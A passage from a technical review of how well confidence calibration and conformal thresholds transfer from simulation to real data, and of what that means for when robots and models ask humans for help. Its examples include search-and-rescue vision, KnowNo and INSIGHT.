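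The rise in coverage from 54.6% to 91.8% overstates the effect of recalibration, as the paper acknowledges. The first figure is for 97 structures, which included every result in the development data, even those where the fit had failed or had changed the crystal's symmetry. The second is for 49 structures drawn from the 64 that had passed the system's automatic checks, and the original interval already covered 50 of those 64 (78.1%). Restricting the sample to structures that passed the checks therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent gain.

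The same figures imply that the original interval covered only 3 of the 33 structures outside that subset. A system could use this pattern to decide when to defer, because checking whether the fit preserved the crystal's symmetry doesn't require the true energy. Handing those 33 cases to a person would have avoided most of the misses, with a help rate of 34%. The interval's width could not have identified these cases, because it was the same for every structure. Nobody tested this as a deferral rule, and the cases came from the development data, so the evidence is only suggestive.

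The cleanest comparison uses 127 structures held out of both calibrations. The interval calibrated on computed structures covered 81.1% of them (73.4–87.0%), and the recalibrated interval covered 95.3% (90.1–97.8%). So the loss of coverage was real, and recalibration corrected it on new measurements.

Coverage overshot the 90% target because the held-out structures had smaller errors than the 49 used for recalibration. Real calibration data closed the sim-to-real gap but did not make one batch of measurements exchangeable with the next. The reference energies are quantum-mechanical calculations, and only the diffraction patterns that went into the system were real measurements.

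### The same correction helped one model and ruined another

A team can transfer a correction that turns raw scores into probabilities, rather than transferring a conformal threshold. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, August 2026) tests this on two vision models from a search-and-rescue robot's software. The images are 505 simulator renderings of a disaster-training arena and 735 photographs of a physical version of the same arena.

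One model classifies the terrain in small square patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The test used 8,058 patches from 52 rendered images and 11,413 patches from 72 photographs. The other model, a segmenter, labels individual pixels and leaves a pixel blank if its confidence is too low.

The researchers fitted three standard corrections on a separate set of 104 rendered images and applied them unchanged to both test sets. Temperature scaling softens all the probabilities by a single constant, Platt scaling here uses a separate curve for each class, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. The table gives the ECE after each correction.

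| Correction | Classifier, simulated | Classifier, real | Segmenter, simulated | Segmenter, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Platt | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

Every correction fitted in simulation removed more than 80% of the terrain classifier's calibration error on real data. For the segmenter, every such correction made the error several times larger, and temperature scaling multiplied it by 18.

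The classifier was similarly overconfident in both settings. It was right on 60.4% of simulated patches and 58.1% of real ones, but its average confidence, inferred from the ECE, was about 99% and 98% respectively. A correction that lowers 99% confidence to roughly 60% in simulation is therefore also about right on real data.

The segmenter labelled 54.0% of the scored pixels correctly in simulation and 98.5% in the real data. Temperature scaling fitted on the simulated data therefore cut its confidence sharply. Its original high confidence was justified on the real pixels, but scaling lowered the average there to about 34%. A robot that asks for help below 90% confidence would have stopped to ask about most of those pixels, although the segmenter had nearly all of them right.

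The segmenter's raw ECE of 0.035 on real images indicates excellent calibration, but only on the pixels that were scored, which were about 0.3% of the total (217,528 of some 66 million). ECE excludes unlabelled pixels, and the model labelled only 1.0% of real pixels, compared with 6.0% of simulated ones. The study also counted only labelled pixels on grass, gravel or wood. By comparison, about 72% of the real patches lay mostly within one of the four terrains, although the segmenter has no class for plain ground.

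Whether a blank pixel leads to a request for help depends on the robot's navigation software. If the software treats blank areas as clear floor, the robot drives into terrain that nobody has assessed. If it requests help with them, the requests cover about 99% of the scene, compared with 94% in simulation, which was already unworkable. Reporting only accuracy and ECE would hide both problems.

A low ECE doesn't show that the classifier's confidence separates good patches from bad. A constant confidence of 60.4%, the classifier's accuracy in simulation, would have an ECE on real patches of 0.604 − 0.581 = 0.023, which is lower than any of the three corrections achieved. The study reports that accuracy follows confidence closely on real patches after isotonic regression, which is encouraging, but it doesn't report how many patches reach high confidence or the error rate above any cut-off.

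The classifier's calibration may not have worsened at all. Its raw ECE rose by 0.018 from simulated to real images, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.032 if every patch is treated as independent. But patches from the same photograph resemble each other, and when the researchers resampled whole images instead, the interval widened to −0.022 to 0.059, which includes zero. The benefit of the corrections, about 0.33, is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but it was measured in only one arena and on 72 test photographs.

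### Prediction sets that rule nothing out

Argüello Ron and colleagues also calibrated conformal sets for the terrain classifier, which has five classes, including background. With ordinary split conformal prediction, every set contained all five classes at all three coverage targets (80%, 90% and 95%), so actual coverage was 100%. A robot that acts only when the set contains a single class, and otherwise asks for help, would have asked about every patch.

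The cause was the score rather than the sim-to-real gap, since the same thing happened on simulated test images. The score adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. This classifier usually gives its top class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the score is about 1 whether that class is right or wrong. Of the 16,673 calibration scores, 87% were within a ten-millionth of 1. Any threshold from the 80th percentile upwards therefore equals 1, and no class can exceed it.

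Tibshirani and colleagues' method, which reweights the simulated cases to resemble the real ones, gave the same full sets because the scores it reweighted were nearly all equal to 1. A simple classifier could tell simulated from real images almost perfectly by their colour statistics, which suggests that the two groups of images barely overlap, so reweighting would have struggled even if the scores had varied more. The terrain classifier's probability correction transferred well despite this visual difference, as one would expect if transfer depends on the distance between scores rather than between images.

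Softening the probabilities before computing the scores reduced the pile-up at 1. At the 90% target, the sets then covered 86.2% of simulated test patches and 93.0% of real ones, and an average set contained about four of the five classes. Coverage fell short of the target on the simulated patches even though they came from the same simulator as the calibration patches. The two groups came from different images, however, and with 104 calibration images, the number of truly independent cases is much smaller than 16,673.

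Adaptive conformal inference came within one percentage point of all three targets on the real patches:

| Target coverage | Actual coverage | Average set size (of 5) | Lowest possible help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.7% | 4.22 | 80% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 3.52 | 63% |
| 80% | 80.6% | 2.53 | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the average set size and does not appear in the paper. If a share s of the sets contain one class and the rest contain five, the average is s + 5(1 − s). For an average of 3.52, s is 37%, and any other mix with the same average has fewer single-class sets. So a robot that asks for help unless exactly one class remains would ask about at least 63% of patches to keep the 90% guarantee. Adaptive inference fixed the error rate, but the help rate would probably still be too high to be workable.

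The experiment also gave the method the correct label after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building wouldn't get. Since this feedback came from real images, the result doesn't show whether a fixed threshold from simulation would have held.

### What the successful transfers have in common

Realistic images don't seem to be necessary for a threshold to survive transfer. Good performance in simulation doesn't protect a threshold either, because the threshold becomes too optimistic if the model improves more in simulation than in reality. In Dolgov's study, retraining part of the network made it more accurate on both rendered and real images, yet the retrained networks lost the most coverage. When the training images were not altered, retraining reduced the average rotation error on sunlamp from 115° to 88°, about a quarter, but made the cone calibrated on rendered images more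 than four times narrower.

The transfers worked when scores near the threshold corresponded to the same accuracy in both settings. The terrain classifier was overconfident by about 40 percentage points in both. For the satellite points, the 95% threshold was above almost all the real scores.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recalibrated 40 driving-scene segmentation models on synthetic images made to imitate a particular change in conditions. This succeeded for 72.5% of models on one real dataset of unfamiliar roads, and for over 90% on each of four changes in conditions in another dataset, though real images from the new conditions worked better. An ordinary simulator doesn't target a known change in this way.

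Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) derived a similar condition mathematically in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*. Their method calibrates on a few real labelled cases and many synthetic ones, and its coverage stays close to the target when the real and synthetic scores have similar distributions. A weaker guarantee holds no matter how much the distributions differ.

The search-and-rescue team could not have predicted from the simulated results which correction would fail. Both models were right 50–60% of the time, both had an ECE around 0.4, and the corrections improved both. Unlabelled photographs would have offered a hint, because the classifier's average confidence hardly changed on real images, while the segmenter labelled a sixth as many pixels as it had in simulation. A change like that is a good reason to distrust a correction, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that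 the correction will work, since a model can become less accurate and stay just as confident.

### From missed regions to requests for help

None of these experiments involved a request for help. They measured whether a stated confidence or region was correct, but a deferral rule also depends on what happens when it is wrong.

An estimate may be good enough to use even when its region excludes the truth. At the 70% target on sunlamp, the pose sets of Chenni and colleagues missed the true pose in 98.5% of images, but the final estimates had an average rotation error of at most 6° and a median position error of about 5 centimetres. Errors of this size could ruin a docking manoeuvre but be harmless during an inspection from 10 metres away. The earlier penalty calculation counted every silent failure as an error, so it probably overstates the penalty for many missions. Dolgov's network was off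 by more than 80° on average on the same photographs, so a region that missed the true pose would usually come with a useless estimate.

The studies also had no helper for the network to ask. An operator looking at the same glare might do no better than the network, and then asking would add delay without reducing errors. People may do much better than the classifier on terrain, because they can see the whole scene from the robot's camera, while the classifier gets only a small patch of it. Coverage and ECE don't depend on how well the helper does.

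Finally, the results are per image, while an operator's workload depends on tasks. If a spacecraft sent the operator a question whenever a pose set was empty, the 90% threshold would trigger a question on 11.6% of lightbox images. Over an approach with 20 independent images, the chance of at least one question would be 1 − 0.884²⁰, or about 92%. But successive frames are not independent, since glare that makes the network fail in one frame is likely to be there in the next. That would concentrate the questions in fewer approaches and also let the same silent failure persist for many consecutive frames.

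## Which calibration methods hold up in benchmarks of distribution shift?

Direct tests on rendered and real images are still few, and each covers only a handful of models. Many more studies examine other kinds of shift and compare correction methods side by side. Much of this research follows the design of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, text and advertising data. They corrected the confidence scores on ordinary held-out data, then measured calibration on increasingly distorted inputs. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

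### How the main corrections work

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts these scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the value that makes the correct answers in the held-out data most probable. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2.

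Isotonic regression fits a never-decreasing step function from confidence to observed accuracy. In *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, Virdee (2026) notes that the result varies a lot when the calibration set is small.

Both methods use only the classifier's output. If the classifier is right on 88% of ordinary photographs with 98% raw confidence, the correction gives 88% for a foggy photograph with the same raw score, even if accuracy at that score has dropped to 60% in fog. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a better correction curve can't fix this, using two possible worlds that produce identical unlabelled data. The system is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Without labels from the new setting, any method has to give the same probability in both worlds, so it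 is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Its confidence can vary with the input because the networks usually agree on a familiar photograph but may disagree on a strange one. If three of five networks give 98% to one class and the other two give nearly all their probability to another, the average for the leading class falls to about 60%. When all the networks make the same mistake, the ensemble is as overconfident as they are.

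### What the 2019 study found

The table gives the ECE for two sets of photographs and for Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks that Ovadia and colleagues distorted by replacing some features with random values. The quartiles are taken over all distorted versions of each dataset.

| Data | Quartile of ECE | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
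| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Lower | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the lower quartile by almost half but the upper quartile by only a fifth. The ensemble cut all three quartiles by 60–70%. The ensembles had ten networks each, though ensembles of five gave most of the benefit.

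The advertising data are a useful warning against treating this as a law. Temperature scaling made calibration worse there, and the ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than a single network's too. (The ensemble did have a better Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities.)

Even with the best calibration method, a cut-off can be badly wrong. In a test on bacterial DNA, Ovadia and colleagues mixed sequences from the training classes with sequences from unknown classes. For every method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, acting on one of those predictions would have an expected penalty above 3.5.

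### Newer benchmarks

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) replaced artificial distortions with natural changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue samples with a different stain. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles again improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted data, as did starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images.

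For single networks, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. This improved calibration under shift whichever correction was used, and once it was controlled for, the choice of correction made no significant difference.

The drawback of fitting with texture images, which have no right answer, was often worse calibration on unshifted data. These images probably lower the fitted confidence everywhere, which makes the system more cautious in general. With a fixed cut-off, the system would also ask more often about ordinary cases. In ensembles, the texture images often worsened calibration under shift, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence. The best approach for ensembles was to apply an ordinary correction to each network before averaging.

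Correcting an underconfident model can also do harm, because underconfidence can offset a later drop in accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones and found the newer ones underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. But distorting the images usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident and 90% accurate, and a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence. Its raw confidence now matches its accuracy, but a correction fitted before the shift would raise that confidence to 90%.

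All four corrections made calibration worse for EVA, another of the newer models, at the two highest distortion strengths. Temperature scaling left its ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction.

The newer models' advantage under shift did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained two of them on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose with distortion, as it usually does. They infer that the earlier robustness came more from training on huge numbers of similar images than from the design of the networks.

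Temperature scaling did almost nothing for some encoders tested on cloudy satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top. The temperature was fitted on 400 clear images per dataset, and artificial cloud was then added. At the middle of five severity levels, average accuracy across the encoders fell from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Their ECE on clear images was only 0.034, so there was little to correct and the fitted temperature was probably close to 1.

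Ensembles helped only partly, and for one encoder they helped slightly under moderate cloud but hurt slightly under the heaviest. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks, because the five members were simple classifiers on top of the same encoder, so their predictions could differ less than those of the separately trained networks in the 2019 study. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

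Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct and state a probability. They fitted corrections to these probabilities on one type of task, such as arithmetic, and applied them to another, such as coding. They made 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges and eight types of task. The table covers the main group of 448, which used eight small judges. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction worsened the Brier score.

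| Correction | Average ECE | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Isotonic, fitted on another task | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt, fitted on another task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |

The more flexible curves did worse, as expected with only 24 labelled answers to fit them on. Fitting on 16 labels from the target task worked better than fitting on 24 from a different task. Results for individual transfers are noisy because each test set also had 24 answers, so only the averages mean much.

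Four somewhat stronger judges had better raw probabilities, and Platt scaling fitted on another task was harmful in 55% of their transfers. Together with the EVA result, this suggests that transferred corrections become riskier as raw confidence estimates improve, because they have less error to remove but can still add just as much.

### Do these results predict what happens after simulation?

These benchmarks resemble transfer from simulation only loosely. Most of them calibrate on clear, real images and test on harder ones, so accuracy falls and the model typically becomes overconfident. A simulator can also make a model look less accurate than it is, as happened with the pixels that the search-and-rescue segmenter labelled, and benchmarks of blur and fog don't test for that. For the same robot's terrain classifier, corrections from simulation removed a larger share of the calibration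 error than temperature scaling did anywhere in the 2019 table.

Calibration rankings often change even between benchmarks. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clear images and again under moderate cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on unshifted ImageNet photographs, but temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods on four sets of medical images.

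How a method works is a better guide than its benchmark ranking. A correction with one parameter is safer than a flexible one when labels are scarce, and an underconfident model needs particular care. Ensembles are probably still the best of these methods, but if every member was trained in the same simulator, they share its errors. In the earlier example of the slippery gripper, the mug looks like those in training, so the networks agree and the ensemble stays confident while the grasp fails.

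### The error rate at one cut-off

ECE is also the wrong measure for anyone who has already chosen a threshold. In one of their tests, Afrin and Shihab accepted a judge's verdict if its probability was at least 0.5 and assigned a loss of 0.5 to declining. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Declining every time would have given a loss of 0.5, so even the uncorrected scores were no better than having no judge. Even a correction that preserves the order of the cases changes which ones a fixed threshold accepts, so anyone who adopts a new correction has to choose the threshold again.

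A model's error rate can hold steady under a distribution shift even when the rate at which it asks for help changes. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with only 6. Ortiz applied the same cut-offs to the model's stated confidence both times.

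| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no cut-off | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Error rate on accepted answers, cut-off 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Share of questions declined, cut-off 0.71 | 36.3% | 46.3% |

If a person answered the declined questions, their workload would rise by more than a quarter, while the error rate on the rest would stay the same. The second error rate comes from only 161 accepted answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

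When the model lost two thirds of the frames, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points and its average stated confidence by about three. That is a fairly good match, since confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Ortiz reads the experiment as a failure because confidence fell so little when so many frames were lost. The probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters followed accuracy less closely. When Ortiz showed the model only the first half of each video, accuracy fell by five points, but confidence measured by these probabilities fell by just one.

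Under more severe shifts, confidence starts to become a less reliable way to rank cases. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when a system declines its least confident 10% of cases, and found that the gain shrank to zero as cloud thickened. Part of that drop would occur even if the system declined only errors, which would raise accuracy by about nine points on clear images (84% accuracy) but by less than two under the heaviest cloud (15% accuracy).

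Their other measure allows a fairer comparison. It is the average error rate over every possible cut-off minus the same average for a perfect ordering, so zero is the best score. At accuracy *a*, a random ordering scores about −*a* ln *a*.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Measured excess error | Random ordering (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Moderate cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 |
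| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The last column was calculated from the average accuracies and is not from the paper. It suggests that ranking images by confidence achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over random ordering on clear images, half under moderate cloud and less than a third under the heaviest cloud. The ranking became much worse but was still better than random, so a stricter cut-off would have avoided some errors under moderate cloud, though it would also have declined most images.

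### When an agent asks, not just how often

All of these tests treat cases one at a time. An agent that takes a series of actions also has to ask for help early enough for the help to be useful. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run straight past it.

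The agent could ask an expert, a second agent trained on the new levels, what to do next. The threshold for asking was a percentile of the agent's confidence across all steps in the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its confidence was lower than it had been on 80% of training steps. In the new levels, each percentile produced almost exactly the intended help rate.

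The agent mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. A team that monitored only the help rate would have missed this and concluded that the threshold had transferred. Help improved the agent's results, but asking at random moments improved them significantly more, because random requests also came early in the level. Rules that triggered requests on unusual observations instead of low confidence did only about as well as random asking.

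Trinh and colleagues trained a much better rule directly on the new levels, with access to the screen image. With that rule, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. They suspect that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, since the coin's position never mattered in training. If so, recalibrating the agent's confidence could not have made it ask at the right time. This result comes from one game with a software helper, but the same problem could arise wherever a simulator keeps something constant that varies in the real world.

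*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a much broader follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. The tests used 19 simulated environments, including games and robot-arm tasks. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a rule trained directly on the test conditions.

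The study also offers a way to tune such a rule before deployment. An agent that has mastered its training tasks rarely fails on them, so those tasks provide few failures to tune on. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a weaker copy of the agent on a small number of tasks, used the full agent as the expert, and chose the rule that worked best for this pair. The method requires an estimate of how well the full agent will do unassisted in the new conditions, so that the copy can be made about equally weak. In practice the match was loose, with the copy's average score up to five times the full agent's. They nevertheless found that the main limit was the simplicity of the candidate rules, not the choice among them. The copy also fails because it has had too little practice, whereas the CoinRun agent failed because it was well practised at the wrong goal. A rule tuned on the copy's hesitant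 mistakes may therefore miss mistakes that the deployed agent makes confidently.

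## Do robots' triggers for asking help work on hardware?

The agents in the last few studies acted in games and simulators, and other software answered their requests for help. A physical robot can also misread the scene or drop what it picks up. Much of the later work on robots that ask for help builds on KnowNo, a planner that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. KnowNo's hardware tests are still unusual because they included answers to the robot's requests.

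### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. KnowNo then goes through four steps:

1. A language model reads a text list of the objects in view and the instruction, and writes four candidate actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the system records the probability of each letter.
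3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches the conformal threshold.
4. If a single option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among those that remain, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

The multiple-choice format avoids scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length. In simulated tests with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help on 79% of tasks when it used the multiple-choice score and on all of them when it used sentence scores.

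A guarantee for each step isn't enough when a task takes several steps. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. They score each sequence by the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct option at any step, so a sequence with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.3. Because the lowest probability reaches a threshold exactly when all of them do, the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what comes later, and the guarantee still covers the whole task.

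This design also addresses part of the problem in *ReDAct*, where help changed the situations that followed. KnowNo is calibrated on sequences in which every earlier step is assumed to be correct. A robot with a reliable helper stays on such a path until the right option is first missing from its set, and the task then already counts as a failure. The completion rate therefore keeps its guarantee if the helper always answers correctly, but the help rate has no guarantee.

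### Good plans and failed grasps

Ren and colleagues ran the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Robot | Target | Plan right | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Arm, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
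| Kitchen robot, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In both cases the plans met the target. The arm's close match to the target is partly luck, because 38 correct plans in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 86%. The arm had to ask for help in almost every trial to be right three times in four. Its prompt included only some of the person's preferences, so it often lacked the information to determine the answer. In a third test, with two arms and only ambiguous instructions, the robot asked in nine out of ten trials and succeeded in nine.

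The kitchen robot's task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower than its rate of correct plans. The difference comes from execution failures, such as failed grasps, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the text describes the objects correctly and the robot can carry out any action it chooses.

A user who hears "85% success" will probably think of completed tasks. About 87% of correct plans succeeded (0.76/0.87), so to complete 85% of tasks, the robot would need correct plans for about 97% of them, if execution stayed equally reliable. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but the robot would ask more questions. It still wouldn't ask about a grasp that is likely to slip, because the score contains no information about grasps.

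### Was this a transfer from simulation?

The hardware tests are weaker evidence about transfer than they look. For each experiment, the researchers defined a distribution of scenarios by specifying the objects, the instructions and the proportion of each kind of ambiguity. They drew 400 calibration scenarios from it at random and took the hardware scenarios from the same distribution. The calibration and hardware scenarios were therefore exchangeable almost by design, and the results mostly confirm what the theorem already implies.

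The threshold may still have transferred from synthetic scenarios to real ones. Labelling the 400 multi-step scenarios took about four hours, or 36 seconds each. That leaves little time to lay out toys on a table, so the calibration scenarios were probably text only. If so, a threshold set on written scenes worked unchanged on physical ones.

The same study tested transfer more explicitly with a comparison rule, which adds options, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a set level. The researchers tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's planning success, then used it on the hardware. The arm's plans were right 76% of the time under both rules, but it asked for help on 72% of steps under the comparison rule and 58% under KnowNo. The paper describes planning success as fixed for the comparison, so it's hard to tell how independent the two matching success rates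 are.

In theory, this kind of transfer should be easy because only the distance between scores matters, and KnowNo's score depends on a short text. If the object detector names everything correctly, a physical scene and a written one produce the same text. The researchers' detector had trouble telling some dark toys apart, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they changed the scenarios to keep such toys from appearing together. Objects in someone's kitchen won't be arranged to avoid this problem, and a planner that receives the wrong object names can be confidently wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that future robots could collect their calibration cases in the user's home.

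A home would also have its own mix of ambiguous instructions, which would affect how often the robot asks for help even if its success rate holds. In simulation, with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo asked for help on 18% of tasks when the instructions used unusual names for objects, 69% when they were vague about position and 79% when they were vague about number.

### A trigger for vision-language-action models

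KnowNo's approach doesn't apply directly to VLA models. Its planner picks from a handful of sentences, but many VLA models produce long strings of tokens that encode motor commands, and an error can build up gradually as the gripper drifts off course.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to predict at each step whether the robot needs help. For every token, the network receives four measures of uncertainty, including how spread out the VLA model's probabilities were and the probability it gave the chosen token. The training data came from 160 rollouts of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. An annotator marked a step as needing help if the planned movement didn't advance the task, which the researchers admit is partly subjective. They also collected 469 rollouts with objects that were in new positions or new to the robot.

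The comparison method applied a conformal threshold to a single uncertainty value per step, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The table uses the version based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. The paper reports the shares of steps needing help that were caught. The other rows are approximations derived from its accuracy, precision and recall figures.

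| | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed help | 27% | 43% |
| Trained trigger: steps flagged | 27% | 25% |
| Trained trigger: needed steps caught | 78% | 43% |
| Conformal threshold: steps flagged | 69% | 71% |
| Conformal threshold: needed steps caught | 82% | 75% |

The trained trigger's rate of help requests hardly changed, although the robot needed help much more often. The share of all steps on which the robot needed help but didn't ask for it rose from about 6% to about 25%. As in the earlier worked example, someone who watched only the number of requests would have missed this increase.

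The conformal threshold's apparently much better performance came almost entirely from flagging so many steps. It still caught 75% of the steps where help was needed, against a target of 80%, but it flagged 71% of all steps, and flagging that many at random would have caught 71% of the needed ones. In the usual conditions its score carried some information, since it caught 82% of the needed steps and random flagging would have caught 69%.

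The trained trigger looks better when judged on whole rollouts. It flagged 96% of failed rollouts in the usual conditions and 91% in the changed ones, but also roughly half of the successful rollouts in both. So it usually gave some warning of a failure, even though it missed many individual steps. Whether that's enough depends on when the warning comes. In a separate timing test, the first request in a failing rollout came around step 6 of about 15. Nobody answered these requests, so the study can't show how many failures a person would have prevented.

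### From the real robot to a simulator

Karli and colleagues also tested transfer, but in the opposite direction. They applied triggers trained on the real robot to 500 simulated rollouts with different tasks. The simulated robot also ran a different version of the VLA model, fine-tuned on simulator data.

| Training data for the trigger | Failed rollouts flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
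| Real robot, usual conditions | 39% | 93% |
| Real robot, usual and changed conditions | 72% | 85% |
| The simulator itself | 91% | 94% |

The paper describes this as effective transfer. That's a fair description of the flags, which were usually right, but the first trigger gave no warning in 61% of failed rollouts. More varied training data helped a lot, which fits the earlier finding that calibration data should contain every important kind of failure. The 72% is uncertain, though, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the ten splits of the data. (The trigger trained in the simulator learned from whole-rollout outcomes instead of step labels, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.)

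The experiment doesn't separate the loss caused by the simulator from the loss caused by the new policy. It also provides little evidence about transfer from simulation to reality. Zollo and Zemel's measurements of VLA confidence don't provide that evidence either, because they come entirely from simulation.

### What does BOKBO's guarantee cover?

BOKBO, the simulated rule for declining to move, comes with a stronger guarantee than either of these systems. Singh and colleagues state that among the movements the robot executes, the share of unsafe ones is at most a chosen limit ε. An operator would want this guarantee because it covers what happens when the robot acts alone, but the formula for the threshold doesn't ensure it.

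The method gives each decision a predicted risk and lets the robot act if the risk is at or below a threshold τ. To choose τ, it takes n calibration decisions and looks for the largest value that satisfies

(number of decisions that are both executed and unsafe) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1).

(The paper prints "infimum", meaning the smallest such value, which would stop the robot from ever moving. The largest must be what its authors intended.)

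The n in the denominator includes decisions on which the robot declined to move, so the formula limits the joint rate, the share of all decisions that are executed and unsafe. The promised conditional rate is the share of executed decisions that are unsafe. It can be higher because it equals the joint rate divided by the share of decisions the robot executes. Similarly, a robot's unassisted actions could be wrong more often than an average conformal guarantee suggests. With ε = 5%, the conditional rate can be up to 6.4% for a robot that acts on 78% of decisions, as BOKBO did in its main test, and up to 25% for a robot that acts on 20%.

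In the simulated tasks, 8.6% of movements were unsafe. If the risk score were pure noise, the formula with 375 calibration decisions would let the robot act about 55% of the time, because unsafe executed movements would then make up 4.7% of all decisions (8.6% of 55%), just within the limit. But declining at random doesn't make the remaining movements safer, so 8.6% of the executed ones would still be unsafe.

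This example contradicts the paper's theorem, which is stated for the conditional rate. The proof relies on a standard result about conformal risk control, a method for limiting an average loss. That result covers the average over all decisions, and the proof doesn't show that it also holds for the executed ones alone.

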